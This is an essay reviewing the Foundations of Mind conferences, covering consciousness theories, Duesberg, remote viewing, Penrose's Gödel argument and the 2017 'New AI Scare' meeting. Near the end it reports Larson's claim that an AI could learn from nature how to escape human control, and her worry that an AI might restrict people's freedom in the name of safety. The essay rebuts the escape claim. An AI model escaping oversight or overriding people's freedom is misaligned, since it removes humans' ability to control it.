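### Consciousness as synchronised gamma waves

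Gamma waves are fast rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, at roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second. Two areas are in synchrony when the gap between their phases, φ₁ − φ₂, stays the same. Researchers often measure this by averaging over N moments:

synchrony = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂))|

The result is 1 if the gap never changes and close to 0 if it varies at random.

In the 2016 introduction, Ó Nualláin said that synchronised gamma waves lasting a fraction of a second or longer characterise conscious states. He compared them to a radio station's carrier wave. The signal has the form A(t) cos(2πft + φ(t)), where f is the carrier's frequency, and changes in the amplitude A and the phase φ carry the content of experience across the whole cortex. Following Freeman, he linked amplitude to meaning and phase to memory. When the signal carries very little content, the state is meditation, which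 can last for hours.

He had some evidence to draw on. In 1999 Eugenio Rodriguez, Francisco Varela and colleagues showed people high-contrast pictures that are hard to recognise as faces, and found more gamma synchrony between distant electrodes when people saw a face than when they saw meaningless shapes. In 2004 Antoine Lutz and colleagues found unusually strong gamma in experienced Buddhist meditators. But muscle activity can easily be mistaken for brain activity in scalp recordings at these frequencies. When Emma Whitham and colleagues temporarily paralysed volunteers in 2007, most of the signal above about 20 cycles a second disappeared, so that part had come from muscles. Recordings from electrodes inside the skull avoid most of this problem, and they show that some clearly visible images produce strong gamma rhythms while others produce almost none.

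In April 2025, *Nature* published a large test of two rival theories of consciousness. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral laboratories recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for up to a second and a half. According to integrated information theory, visual areas at the back of the brain should stay synchronised for as long as a person sees an image. According to global neuronal workspace theory, the front of the brain broadcasts what a person sees, with a burst of activity when the image appears and another when it disappears. The researchers didn't find the sustained synchrony, and the second burst was mostly missing.

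The study didn't test Ó Nualláin's account directly, and everyone saw the images clearly, so it couldn't compare them with images people missed. The results are still a problem for his account, because it combines synchrony from one side with global broadcasting from the other. He can reply that he only requires synchrony for a fraction of a second. Another 2025 study, in *Science*, did compare faint images that patients noticed with ones they didn't. Zepeng Fang and colleagues found brief synchrony between the thalamus, deep in the brain, and the prefrontal cortex, but theta, a much slower rhythm than gamma, drove it. So synchrony may well matter for consciousness even if gamma isn't its signature.

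Two further parts of the account fail on simple arithmetic. Ó Nualláin (2016), in *Bionoetics*, says the brain's power consumption varies from 20% of the body's total to ten thousand times less. In a resting adult that would be a fall from about 20 watts to 2 milliwatts, whereas general anaesthesia lowers the brain's energy use by only about half. He also offers a solution to the hard problem, though he elsewhere calls the problem nonsense. The solution comes from William Hoffman, who argued that because nerve signals travel at only 2 to 5 metres per second, special relativity forces a distinction between the self and the outside world. But relativistic effects depend on speed relative to the speed of light, and at 5 metres per second they are about one part in 10¹⁶.

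### Duesberg on cancer and HIV

Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley molecular biologist, gave the keynote, "Is carcinogenesis a form of speciation?", at the 2016 panel on biology. Cosmos and History's *Foundations of Mind III* (2016) contains no paper by him. Human cells normally have 46 chromosomes, and cells with extra or missing ones are called aneuploid. Duesberg argued that aneuploidy causes cancer by disturbing thousands of genes at once, and that a tumour resembles a new species with its own set of chromosomes. In Ó Nualláin's view, the theory explains why cancer is generally not inherited and often appears decades after exposure to a carcinogen.

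Cancer researchers agree that aneuploidy is important. Nearly nine in ten tumours have it, and in 2023 Jason Sheltzer's laboratory at Yale showed that some cancer cells depend on it. When his team removed an extra piece of chromosome 1 from cancer cells, the cells largely lost their ability to form tumours. Part of the reason was a single gene on that piece, MDM4, which weakens one of the body's main defences against cancer. The experiment therefore supports Duesberg's view that abnormal chromosomes matter, but not his attempt to explain cancer by them instead of by cancer genes. Drugs that block one mutant protein can also control some cancers for years. And people with Down syndrome, who have an extra chromosome 21 in every cell, get fewer solid tumours than other people, though more leukaemia.

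Ó Nualláin also wrote that Duesberg had become notorious for "correctly pointing out" that explanations of how HIV causes AIDS were incomplete. This badly understates Duesberg's claim that HIV is harmless and that recreational drugs, and even the medicines given for HIV, cause AIDS. People with haemophilia provided a clear test, because contaminated blood products infected some of them and not others. Sarah Darby and colleagues followed British patients with severe haemophilia and found in 1995 that the yearly death rate had stayed at 8 per 1,000 among the uninfected but reached 81 per 1,000 among those with HIV. Drugs that suppress the virus have since made a usually fatal infection manageable.

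The denial also did harm outside science. Duesberg sat on an advisory panel for South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki, whose government delayed HIV treatment. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. Duesberg's work on chromosomes still deserved a hearing, but readers of Ó Nualláin's introduction would not learn how thoroughly scientists had refuted him on HIV.

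### Pribram's waves and Freeman's field

The January 2017 conference honoured Freeman, who had died the previous April, and his teacher Karl Pribram. The announcement predicted that the big American and Asian brain projects would soon collapse because they relied on overly simple models of neurons, but they did not. The American project helped pay for the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, and researchers have used part of the fly's wiring to predict how neurons in its visual system respond to movement.

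Pribram thought that the brain turns what the senses receive into waves. A Fourier transform describes any pattern, such as the brightness f(x) along a line, as a sum of waves, and gives the strength of each frequency k:

F(k) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πikx) dx

A pure Fourier transform shows which frequencies a picture contains but doesn't directly show where they are. The physicist Dennis Gabor's version analyzes one small window of the picture at a time, so it keeps some information about both frequency and location. Many cells in the visual cortex respond roughly like Gabor's filters, firing most for stripes of a certain width and angle in one small part of the visual field.

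Pribram went further and compared memory to a hologram, a photograph of interfering light waves in which each fragment contains a blurred version of the whole scene. The comparison fitted the finding that rats could lose large parts of their cortex and still remember a maze. It fits vision less well, because a small injury to the primary visual cortex leaves a blind patch in one place rather than a slight blur everywhere.

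Ó Nualláin had built a computer simulation of Pribram's theory. Its neurons adjust how long they take to receive each other's signals, and compete until each is tuned to a particular frequency. The simulation supports the idea that neurons can learn to work as frequency filters, but it can't show that real neurons store memories as holograms.

Freeman worked on a larger scale, with groups of about 10,000 neurons. He accepted that Pribram might be right about the first stages of perception, but thought that an animal's history then reshapes the result. With the Italian physicist Giuseppe Vitiello, he developed a quantum field theory of these large patterns. Water molecules are electric dipoles, with a slightly positive side and a slightly negative one, and they normally point in all directions. In the model, a stimulus makes many of them line up, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry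 breaking. This produces waves that take almost no energy to create. A memory, in the model, is a particular number of these wave quanta in the brain's lowest energy state.

The difficulty is to explain why a new memory doesn't overwrite the last one. Vitiello's answer starts from the fact that a brain constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings. He adds a mathematical "double", which represents the surroundings, and requires the number of quanta N in the brain to equal the number Ñ in the double:

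N − Ñ = 0

Any value of N satisfies this equation, so there are unlimited lowest states, each of which can hold a different memory. Freeman and Vitiello, unlike Stapp, treated neurons themselves as classical objects and gave the conscious observer no special power over collapse.

Their model reproduces some features of Freeman's recordings, such as sudden changes between ordered patterns, but his earlier classical equations could reproduce much the same features. Nobody has detected the ordered water in a living brain, and in ordinary liquid water the molecules lose their orientation within about ten trillionths of a second. Pribram's theory is therefore better supported, at least for the early stages of vision.

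### Orch OR and the microtubules

SF Station's *Quantum Mechanics Meets Neurodynamics* lists 16 confirmed speakers, including the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. He became interested in microtubules as a medical student in the early 1970s and began working with the physicist Roger Penrose in the mid-1990s, according to the Center for Consciousness Studies' *Bios TSC 2004 Conference Chairs* (2024). Microtubules are hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for moving material around.

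The theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. "Objective reduction" is Penrose's idea that superpositions collapse by themselves, without an observer. If an object is in two places at once, its gravity bends space and time in two ways at once, and Penrose thinks that this is unstable. The superposition should last for about

τ ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements. Hameroff added that microtubules in many neurons share a superposition, that the brain "orchestrates" it through their inputs, and that each collapse is a moment of experience. By the two men's estimate, a superposition of about a billion tubulins would collapse after half a second. To get 40 moments of experience a second, to match gamma waves, the brain would need about 20 billion.

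Hameroff called Orch OR the "most easily falsifiable theory of consciousness" in the title of a 2020 article on the University of Arizona's *Peer Reviewed Publications* page. People often cite two experiments from 2024 in its favour. Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and they took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules, as Hameroff predicted. But microtubules have many ordinary jobs in neurons, and the result could reflect a disturbance to one of those rather than a quantum effect.

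In the other, Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on tubulin. Assembled microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the light than loose tubulin did, as expected if many molecules absorb and emit it together. This is good evidence of a collective quantum effect in a protein structure at ordinary temperatures. But the effect ends within billionths of a second, and Orch OR requires superpositions that last millions of times longer.

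Physicists have tested the collapse half of the theory separately. In Lajos Diósi's detailed version, collapse gives charged particles tiny kicks, so all matter should emit faint X-rays. An experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy ruled out the simplest form of Diósi's version in 2021, and in 2025 the XENONnT detector in the same laboratory made the limit about five times stricter. Penrose says collapse as he conceives it would not produce this radiation. His position protects the theory from these results but makes it harder to falsify than Hameroff says.

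People within FOM objected too. The physicist John Hagelin had a talk in the same session titled to the effect that quantum gravity involves no objective reduction. Ó Nualláin reports Stapp's objection that Orch OR would produce creatures with moments of consciousness but no memory, and so no thought. Neither Hameroff nor Hagelin has a paper in the proceedings.

### Remote viewing

Parapsychology had been moving closer to the centre of the programme. The 2016 call included the question of whether Rupert Sheldrake's "morphic fields", supposed fields through which things inherit the habits of earlier ones, might explain simultaneous discoveries and extrasensory perception. Ó Nualláin speculated that year that conscious experiences leave traces in a shared realm, and that telepathy might draw on them. In January 2017 the afternoon opened with a session called "Neurodynamics, Dreams and Psi",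 with Russell Targ as the first speaker.

Targ, a laser physicist, began researching remote viewing with Harold Puthoff at the Stanford Research Institute in 1972. The viewer stayed in the laboratory with one experimenter while others drove to a randomly chosen place nearby. The viewer then described what the others might be seeing. Later a judge visited all the places and matched them to transcripts of the descriptions. In the best-known series, with a former police commissioner called Pat Price, the judge matched seven of nine correctly. Someone matching at random would get one right on average, and seven or more only about once in 10,000 tries.

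That calculation assumes the transcripts contained no other clues. David Marks and Richard Kammann found that they did, including references to places from earlier sessions. Using these clues and a list of the sites in the order they were visited, Marks and Kammann could match transcripts to sites without going to any of them. They also tried to repeat the effect and failed. In 1980 Charles Tart, Puthoff and Targ reported that they had edited out the clues and a new judge had again matched seven of nine transcripts, but Marks replied that some clues remained. The Price series is too compromised to settle the question.

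American intelligence agencies nonetheless funded this work for more than 20 years, at a cost of about $20 million. In 1995 the CIA commissioned the American Institutes for Research to review it. The institute's two outside experts were the statistician Jessica Utts, who had worked with the programme, and the psychologist Ray Hyman, a long-standing critic of parapsychology. They concentrated on newer experiments, in which a computer typically chose a picture and a judge ranked five pictures by their similarity to the viewer's description. The right picture would come first 20% of the time by chance.

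Utts concluded that psychic functioning "has been well established" by the standards of other sciences. Hyman agreed that the results were too strong to be statistical flukes and said he couldn't point to an obvious flaw. He still thought her conclusion was premature, because the same person had directed the research and judged the remote viewing, and independent laboratories had not replicated the research. He argued that a result above chance shows only that something other than chance produced it, possibly an undetected mistake.

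The institute sided mostly with Hyman. It accepted that the laboratory results showed a statistical effect but not that remote viewing explained it. It also found that the viewers' reports had been too vague to guide a single intelligence operation, and the CIA ended the programme. Hyman had the better argument in 1995, and it has grown stronger since, because parapsychologists have not developed an experiment that sceptical laboratories can reliably repeat.

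### Open inquiry and equal billing

Ó Nualláin defends these programmes on the grounds that nobody yet has a satisfactory science of mind. In 2015 he insisted on "the right of free inquiry" and refused any "premature closure" on the subject's main questions. He opened the call for the 2016 conference with "Yes, new age as well as hard science". But he also criticises his allies. In his introduction to the 2017 volume, he attacks a book by Kafatos and the wellness author Deepak Chopra for using "consciousness" to mean the whole universe, although Kafatos had chaired a panel in 2016 and has a paper in the same volume.

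The history of some of his speakers strengthens this defence. Elizabeth Rauscher and George Weissmann founded the Fundamental Fysiks Group in Berkeley in 1975, where physicists discussed quantum entanglement and psychic powers together. One member, Nick Herbert, designed a device meant to send signals faster than light. It couldn't work, but other physicists, in finding out why, proved that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. That theorem is now basic to quantum cryptography. Herbert's mistake was useful because his proposal was precise and experts took the trouble to refute it.

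The objection is that giving ideas equal time on a programme can make them seem equally well supported when they are not. Similar complaints followed the much larger Science of Consciousness conference in Tucson in April 2016. Johnson (2016), in *Science of Consciousness Conference Is Carnival of the Mind*, described choosing between eight simultaneous sessions, with one room discussing the physiology of brain cells and another the idea that everything has mindlike qualities. Nixon (2017) reports that the science writer John Horgan, who also attended, claimed that scientific standards had fallen.

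FOM is more exposed to this objection than Tucson was, because its organiser vouches for some of the weakest material. He tells readers that the experiments on "the further reaches of human perception" will convince the unbiased among them, and he refers to "attested" cases of reincarnation. In the 2017 volume, Cosmos and History printed papers on psychic phenomena and energy healing in the same format as Stapp's physics, without telling newcomers how differently other scientists regard the two. Inviting Targ was defensible, but the January 2017 programme listed no talk intended to examine his experiments critically, whereas in 2014 Stapp had faced a critic who worked through his equations.

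## The 2017 conference on whether machines can have minds

Nine months after Targ's talk, FOM returned to CIIS in San Francisco for "The New AI Scare", on 3 and 4 November 2017. In its call for papers, Foundations of Mind (2017) listed then-current fears about AI, including mass unemployment and computers that would keep people as pets. It invited authors to explain what computers still couldn't do and "above all why that is the case". It especially wanted them to revisit Roger Penrose's argument that human thought is not computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce it.

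The event conflated three largely independent questions: what machines can do, whether they can be conscious, and whether they are dangerous. A machine might outperform people at every task without experiencing anything, and a missile is dangerous without being conscious.

### Who spoke and who only published

Foundations of Mind's *Draft schedule fom 5 Nov 3-4 2017 CIIS SF* (2017), from three weeks before the event, names 23 people. The conference launched Henry Stapp's new book on free will, and he had the main slot on Friday afternoon. Saturday began with talks on psychotropic drugs, mental illness and qigong, a Chinese practice of movement and breathing. Only three talks had titles that were clearly about AI, those by Cynthia Sue Larson, the physicist Wolfgang Baer and the biofield researcher Beverly Rubik.

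A draft schedule shows only who planned to speak. In his introduction to the proceedings, *Foundations of Mind V*, Ó Nualláin (2018) confirms that he opened the conference and says that Larson's report omits his talk because of the Bay Area traffic. Jack Sarfatti was in London for an event marking the centenary of the physicist David Bohm. Varanasi Ramabrahmam contributed a paper without travelling from India. The papers by Christopher Langan, Jack DuVall and Leanne Whitney came from a separate session on the sacred in October.

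Cosmos and History's *Foundations of Mind V* (2018) has 22 articles besides the introduction, and only four have AI in their titles. Stapp and the cosmologist Brian Swimme were on the schedule but have no paper in the volume.

### What machines can do

Ó Nualláin had already written in the 2016 book that "Big Data" could not overcome "inherent limitations" in translation, speech recognition, image understanding and robot navigation. In his view, true machine intelligence would need a paradigm shift, and researchers were getting further from credible neural networks that could process language.

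The timing was unlucky, because in October 2016 Microsoft researchers reported a program that transcribed recorded telephone conversations with an error rate of 5.9%, about the same as that of professional transcribers. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks that autumn and reported about 60% fewer errors than with its old system. In 2015, a program had already labelled photographs more accurately than a trained person on the standard ImageNet test. Labelling a photograph isn't the same as understanding it, but current models can also answer detailed questions about what a picture shows.

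In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which processes each word in relation to the words around it. His defenders could say this was the paradigm shift, but much of the transformer's advantage is that it can learn from far more text, so it is weak evidence for the claim that more data wouldn't help. It also doesn't draw on the neurodynamics or quantum physics that FOM recommended.

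In the 2017 call, Ó Nualláin added that checking a translation takes at least as long as producing one. Spence Green, Jeffrey Heer and Christopher Manning tested a similar claim in 2013 and found that professional translators who corrected a machine's draft finished faster and produced better translations than those who started from nothing. Ó Nualláin also said that 99.9% accuracy isn't good enough even for an academic textbook. Requiring higher accuracy than that is reasonable for some texts, but few human translators achieve it either.

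He also called it "a safe bet" that nobody would be ordering a driverless taxi to a random destination of their choice before 2022. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs, and passengers could choose any destination within that area. Ó Nualláin was wrong if "random destination" means any address within a service area, but right if it means anywhere an ordinary taxi would go. Driverless taxis still keep to fixed areas, but in early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week.

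Ó Nualláin put the recent successes of "Deep Thought" down to an old algorithm on faster computers. He presumably meant the company DeepMind, since Deep Thought was a chess computer of the 1980s. The algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a network's settings w to reduce its error L on a few examples:

new w = w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the step size. The method does date from the 1950s, and computers had become vastly faster. But if slow computers had limited it, still faster ones were a reason to expect more progress.

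Two months after the conference, he told an online discussion group that AI was "still very primitive", posting as University of Ireland (2018) in *Foundations of Mind V "The new AI scare" proceedings now online*. This was defensible in January 2018, when most systems could do only the one task they had been trained for, but it is plainly untrue now. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture is a long-standing claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that month that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof introduced a completely new construction. The same month Anthropic published a faster method for a central problem in logic in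 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal model had found the core of the method with no human input.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

If correct, Penrose's argument would set a limit that no progress could remove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

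Take a formal system F that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel gave every statement a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be about other statements, or about itself. This let him construct a sentence G for which F proves

G ↔ "F does not prove G"

Suppose F is consistent and proves G. A computer can check that proof, so F can also prove that the proof exists. But G is equivalent to there being no such proof, so F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

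Lucas and Penrose apply the theorem to people:

1. Suppose a computer program could reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning. Then some formal system F proves exactly what she can prove.
2. Her reasoning is sound, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G.
4. She can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. She can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts the first step. So no program reproduces her reasoning.

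The fourth step is flawed. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if F describes her own mind, the argument assumes that she can know something F cannot prove, which is the ability in dispute.

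Mathematicians have good reasons to trust simple systems such as ordinary arithmetic. But nobody has a list of the axioms behind their own thinking, and experts can be wrong even when they are confident. Gottlob Frege believed his foundation for arithmetic was consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Hilary Putnam made the basic objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

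Penrose tried to avoid the objection in his 1994 book by having the mathematician suppose, for the sake of argument, that she *is* F and knows that she reasons soundly. David Chalmers answered that her certainty about her own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not her mind is a computer. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Penrose, that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no person could ever solve. Aaronson reports in *Can computers become conscious?* that when he and Penrose later spoke at the same event, Penrose's talk still closely followed his two books.

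AI's recent proofs don't refute Penrose. He accepts that computers can prove difficult theorems, but claims that every program misses at least one truth that people can see. No list of the theorems a program does prove could show otherwise. Lean's logic is itself a formal system with a Gödel sentence. The proofs don't help Penrose either, since computers can also check Gödel's reasoning. Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check the proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and Lawrence Paulson did the same for the second in 2013. The new proofs do weaken the impression that mathematical insight must come from something no computer has.

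### Whether machines can be conscious

Even if the argument succeeded, it would only show that people can work out something that computers can't. It would leave open whether computers have experiences. Sarfatti, who rejects Penrose's account, thinks some machines could have them.

His theory starts from the pilot-wave theory that Bohm published in 1952. In Bohm's theory a particle always has a definite position, and a wave ψ steers it. For a single particle of mass m, the velocity is

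v = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

where ∇ψ describes how the wave changes from place to place and Im takes the imaginary part of a complex number. There is no collapse, and the particle has no effect on the wave.

Sarfatti and Shimansky (2018), in *Solution to David Chalmers's "Hard Problem"*, regard this one-way influence of the wave on the particle as a sign that something is missing. They add a "back-reaction" of the particle on the wave, following Einstein's example. In special relativity, space and time affect matter but matter does not affect them, whereas in general relativity matter bends both. They think the wave is intrinsically mental and that experiences are the imprints matter leaves on it.

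For this to happen in a brain, some part of it must hold delicate quantum states. Sarfatti and Shimansky suggest phosphorus nuclei or the microtubules of Orch OR, though Sarfatti rejects collapse as an explanation of consciousness. They answer the objection that a warm brain would destroy such states with Herbert Fröhlich's idea that a steady supply of energy can make many particles vibrate together. Metabolism would supply this energy in a living thing, and an engineer could supply it in a machine, so they expect "naturally conscious" AI. They even imagine copying Stephen Hawking's consciousness to a healthy body or an android.

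The theory has serious problems. If matter could act on the wave in this way, the standard rule for quantum probabilities would fail and people could send signals through entanglement. Sarfatti and Shimansky accept both consequences, but there is no experimental evidence for either. Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues calculated in 2009 that the coherent form of Fröhlich's effect would need conditions that don't occur in living tissue. Calling the wave mental also doesn't explain why an imprint on it should feel like anything. Ó Nualláin printed the paper but told readers that its claim to have solved the hard problem was "not really borne out".

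Ó Nualláin himself is much more skeptical about conscious machines. He follows Stapp's dualism and thinks that even a working quantum computer couldn't put questions to nature as people do. Elsewhere in the same introduction, he suggests that an observer needs intentionality, the capacity to be directed at something, and enough formal power for standard arithmetic. Computers can already do arithmetic, so the remaining question is whether they can have intentionality. He traces a primitive form of it to loops of sensing and moving like those the Roomba vacuum cleaner simulates. He could reply that a Roomba lacks the unstable dynamics of a brain, but that looks like an engineering problem rather than a barrier in principle.

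Later in 2018 Ó Nualláin wrote that the theories of Stapp, Sarfatti and others all give the human mind a capacity "beyond Turing computability". Quantum physics alone doesn't provide such a capacity, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly, and anyone can attach a source of quantum randomness to a computer. Sarfatti and Shimansky mainly hope that their physics would solve very hard problems quickly, but an ordinary computer can solve many such problems, like finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities, given enough time.

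In *Continuity, Time, and "Artificial Intelligence"*, the philosopher Stan McDaniel (2018) argues that memory requires experience and that only living things have experience. He rejects the idea that a brain stores memories the way a computer stores data. Physicists' smallest unit of time is about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, so by his reckoning a brain would have to store about 10⁴³ separate moments to remember one second. He prefers Henri Bergson's view that a person's past endures in the present and that people remember everything.

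No theory of stored memory requires a record of every such moment, just as a film needs only 24 frames a second. Experiments also provide direct evidence for physical memory traces. In 2012 Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues marked the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a place. Later, when the mice were in a different place, the researchers switched those neurons on with light, and the mice froze. McDaniel supports the claim that only living things have experience mostly by asking readers whether their computer experiences anything.

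Baer (2018), in *Countering the Artificial Intelligence Threat*, starts from almost the opposite position. He thinks that all matter has some primitive experience, but that a computer's is probably closer to a rock's than to a bat's. His better argument is that if a person and a computer both look at an apple and write "apple", the matching words don't show that they had matching experiences.

Functionalists agree that one matching word proves very little. They hold that a mind depends on how a system's parts are organised and what they do, so a machine with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. Chalmers supports a version of this with a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Her behaviour wouldn't change, and she would never report that anything was missing. If her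 experience still faded, she would be badly wrong about her own mind while thinking normally, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Critics reply that a copy of the brain's signals might leave out something that matters, as a simulated storm leaves out the water. Chalmers's argument also gives no reason to think that today's chatbots have the right organisation.

In January 2026, researchers at Rethink Priorities published the first results of their Digital Consciousness Model, which estimates the probability that a system is conscious by combining evidence under many competing views of consciousness. They found that the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. It counted much more strongly against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The estimates depend on how much weight each view deserves, which nobody knows how to settle. Language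 models have also changed a great deal since 2024.

### Whether machines are dangerous

Baer thought that computers experience hardly anything, and concluded from this that fears of them threatening human existence are misplaced. This doesn't follow, because a machine's power to harm people depends on what it does. He was more convincing when he warned that the people behind the tool might enslave others in pursuit of their agenda.

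Larson (2018) was more worried. In *If Artificial Intelligence Asks Questions, Will Nature Answer?*, she says that any thinker, including a machine, could put Stapp's yes-or-no questions to nature. She says that if an advanced AI asked how to escape from human control, nature would show it how. She points to a Cornell University program that could already write reading comprehension questions.

The Cornell program's questions were sentences, but Stapp uses "question" to mean a conscious mind's choice about what to observe. Larson would have to show that a machine could make such choices. Even then, nature's "yes" or "no" would settle only whether a particular observation occurs, with the usual quantum probabilities, and wouldn't supply an escape plan. Her more practical concern, which doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, is that people might hand over one decision after another until an AI,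 following its instructions to keep them safe, restricted their freedom.

The sharpest challenge came outside the conference, in the online discussion of January 2018. Paul Werbos, who had described backpropagation, a way of training neural networks, in his 1974 doctoral thesis, asked sarcastically whether Sarfatti was now going to explain AI. Ó Nualláin replied that Sarfatti's subject was physics and that he himself was probably the only contributor with a doctorate in computer science. He believed that Musk, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had "hustled up" the scare to get new funding.

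Werbos answered that the threat of "Terminator AI" was "far more real than most people know". He said a researcher who had invited him to give a keynote talk in December 2016 was appalled to learn that killer drones were using his algorithm to decide whom to kill. He compared the available safety measures to drawing happy faces on the drones in crayon. Ó Nualláin recommended a book about the military abuse of drones and said he was deeply sceptical of what Werbos had called the world's top meeting on the subject. Menas Kafatos thought both men were right.

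Ó Nualláin's own call for papers had raised the use of AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A primitive system that picks the wrong target is dangerous because it is primitive. Werbos did not name the algorithm or the drone in his story, so nobody can check it. But a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though it did not establish that the drones had chosen and killed anyone by themselves.

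Ó Nualláin never really answered Werbos's point. Researchers can have a financial interest in a warning that is true. The accusation also fits Musk badly. Concern about AI did benefit the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, but Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015 to pay for research on AI safety.

FOM planned to continue the discussion in Italy. For the April 2018 meeting near Siena, Ó Nualláin proposed that the residents watch *Blade Runner* and its sequel together and discuss the AI scare "in all its manifestations". FOM also announced a summer school on natural and artificial intelligence for that September.
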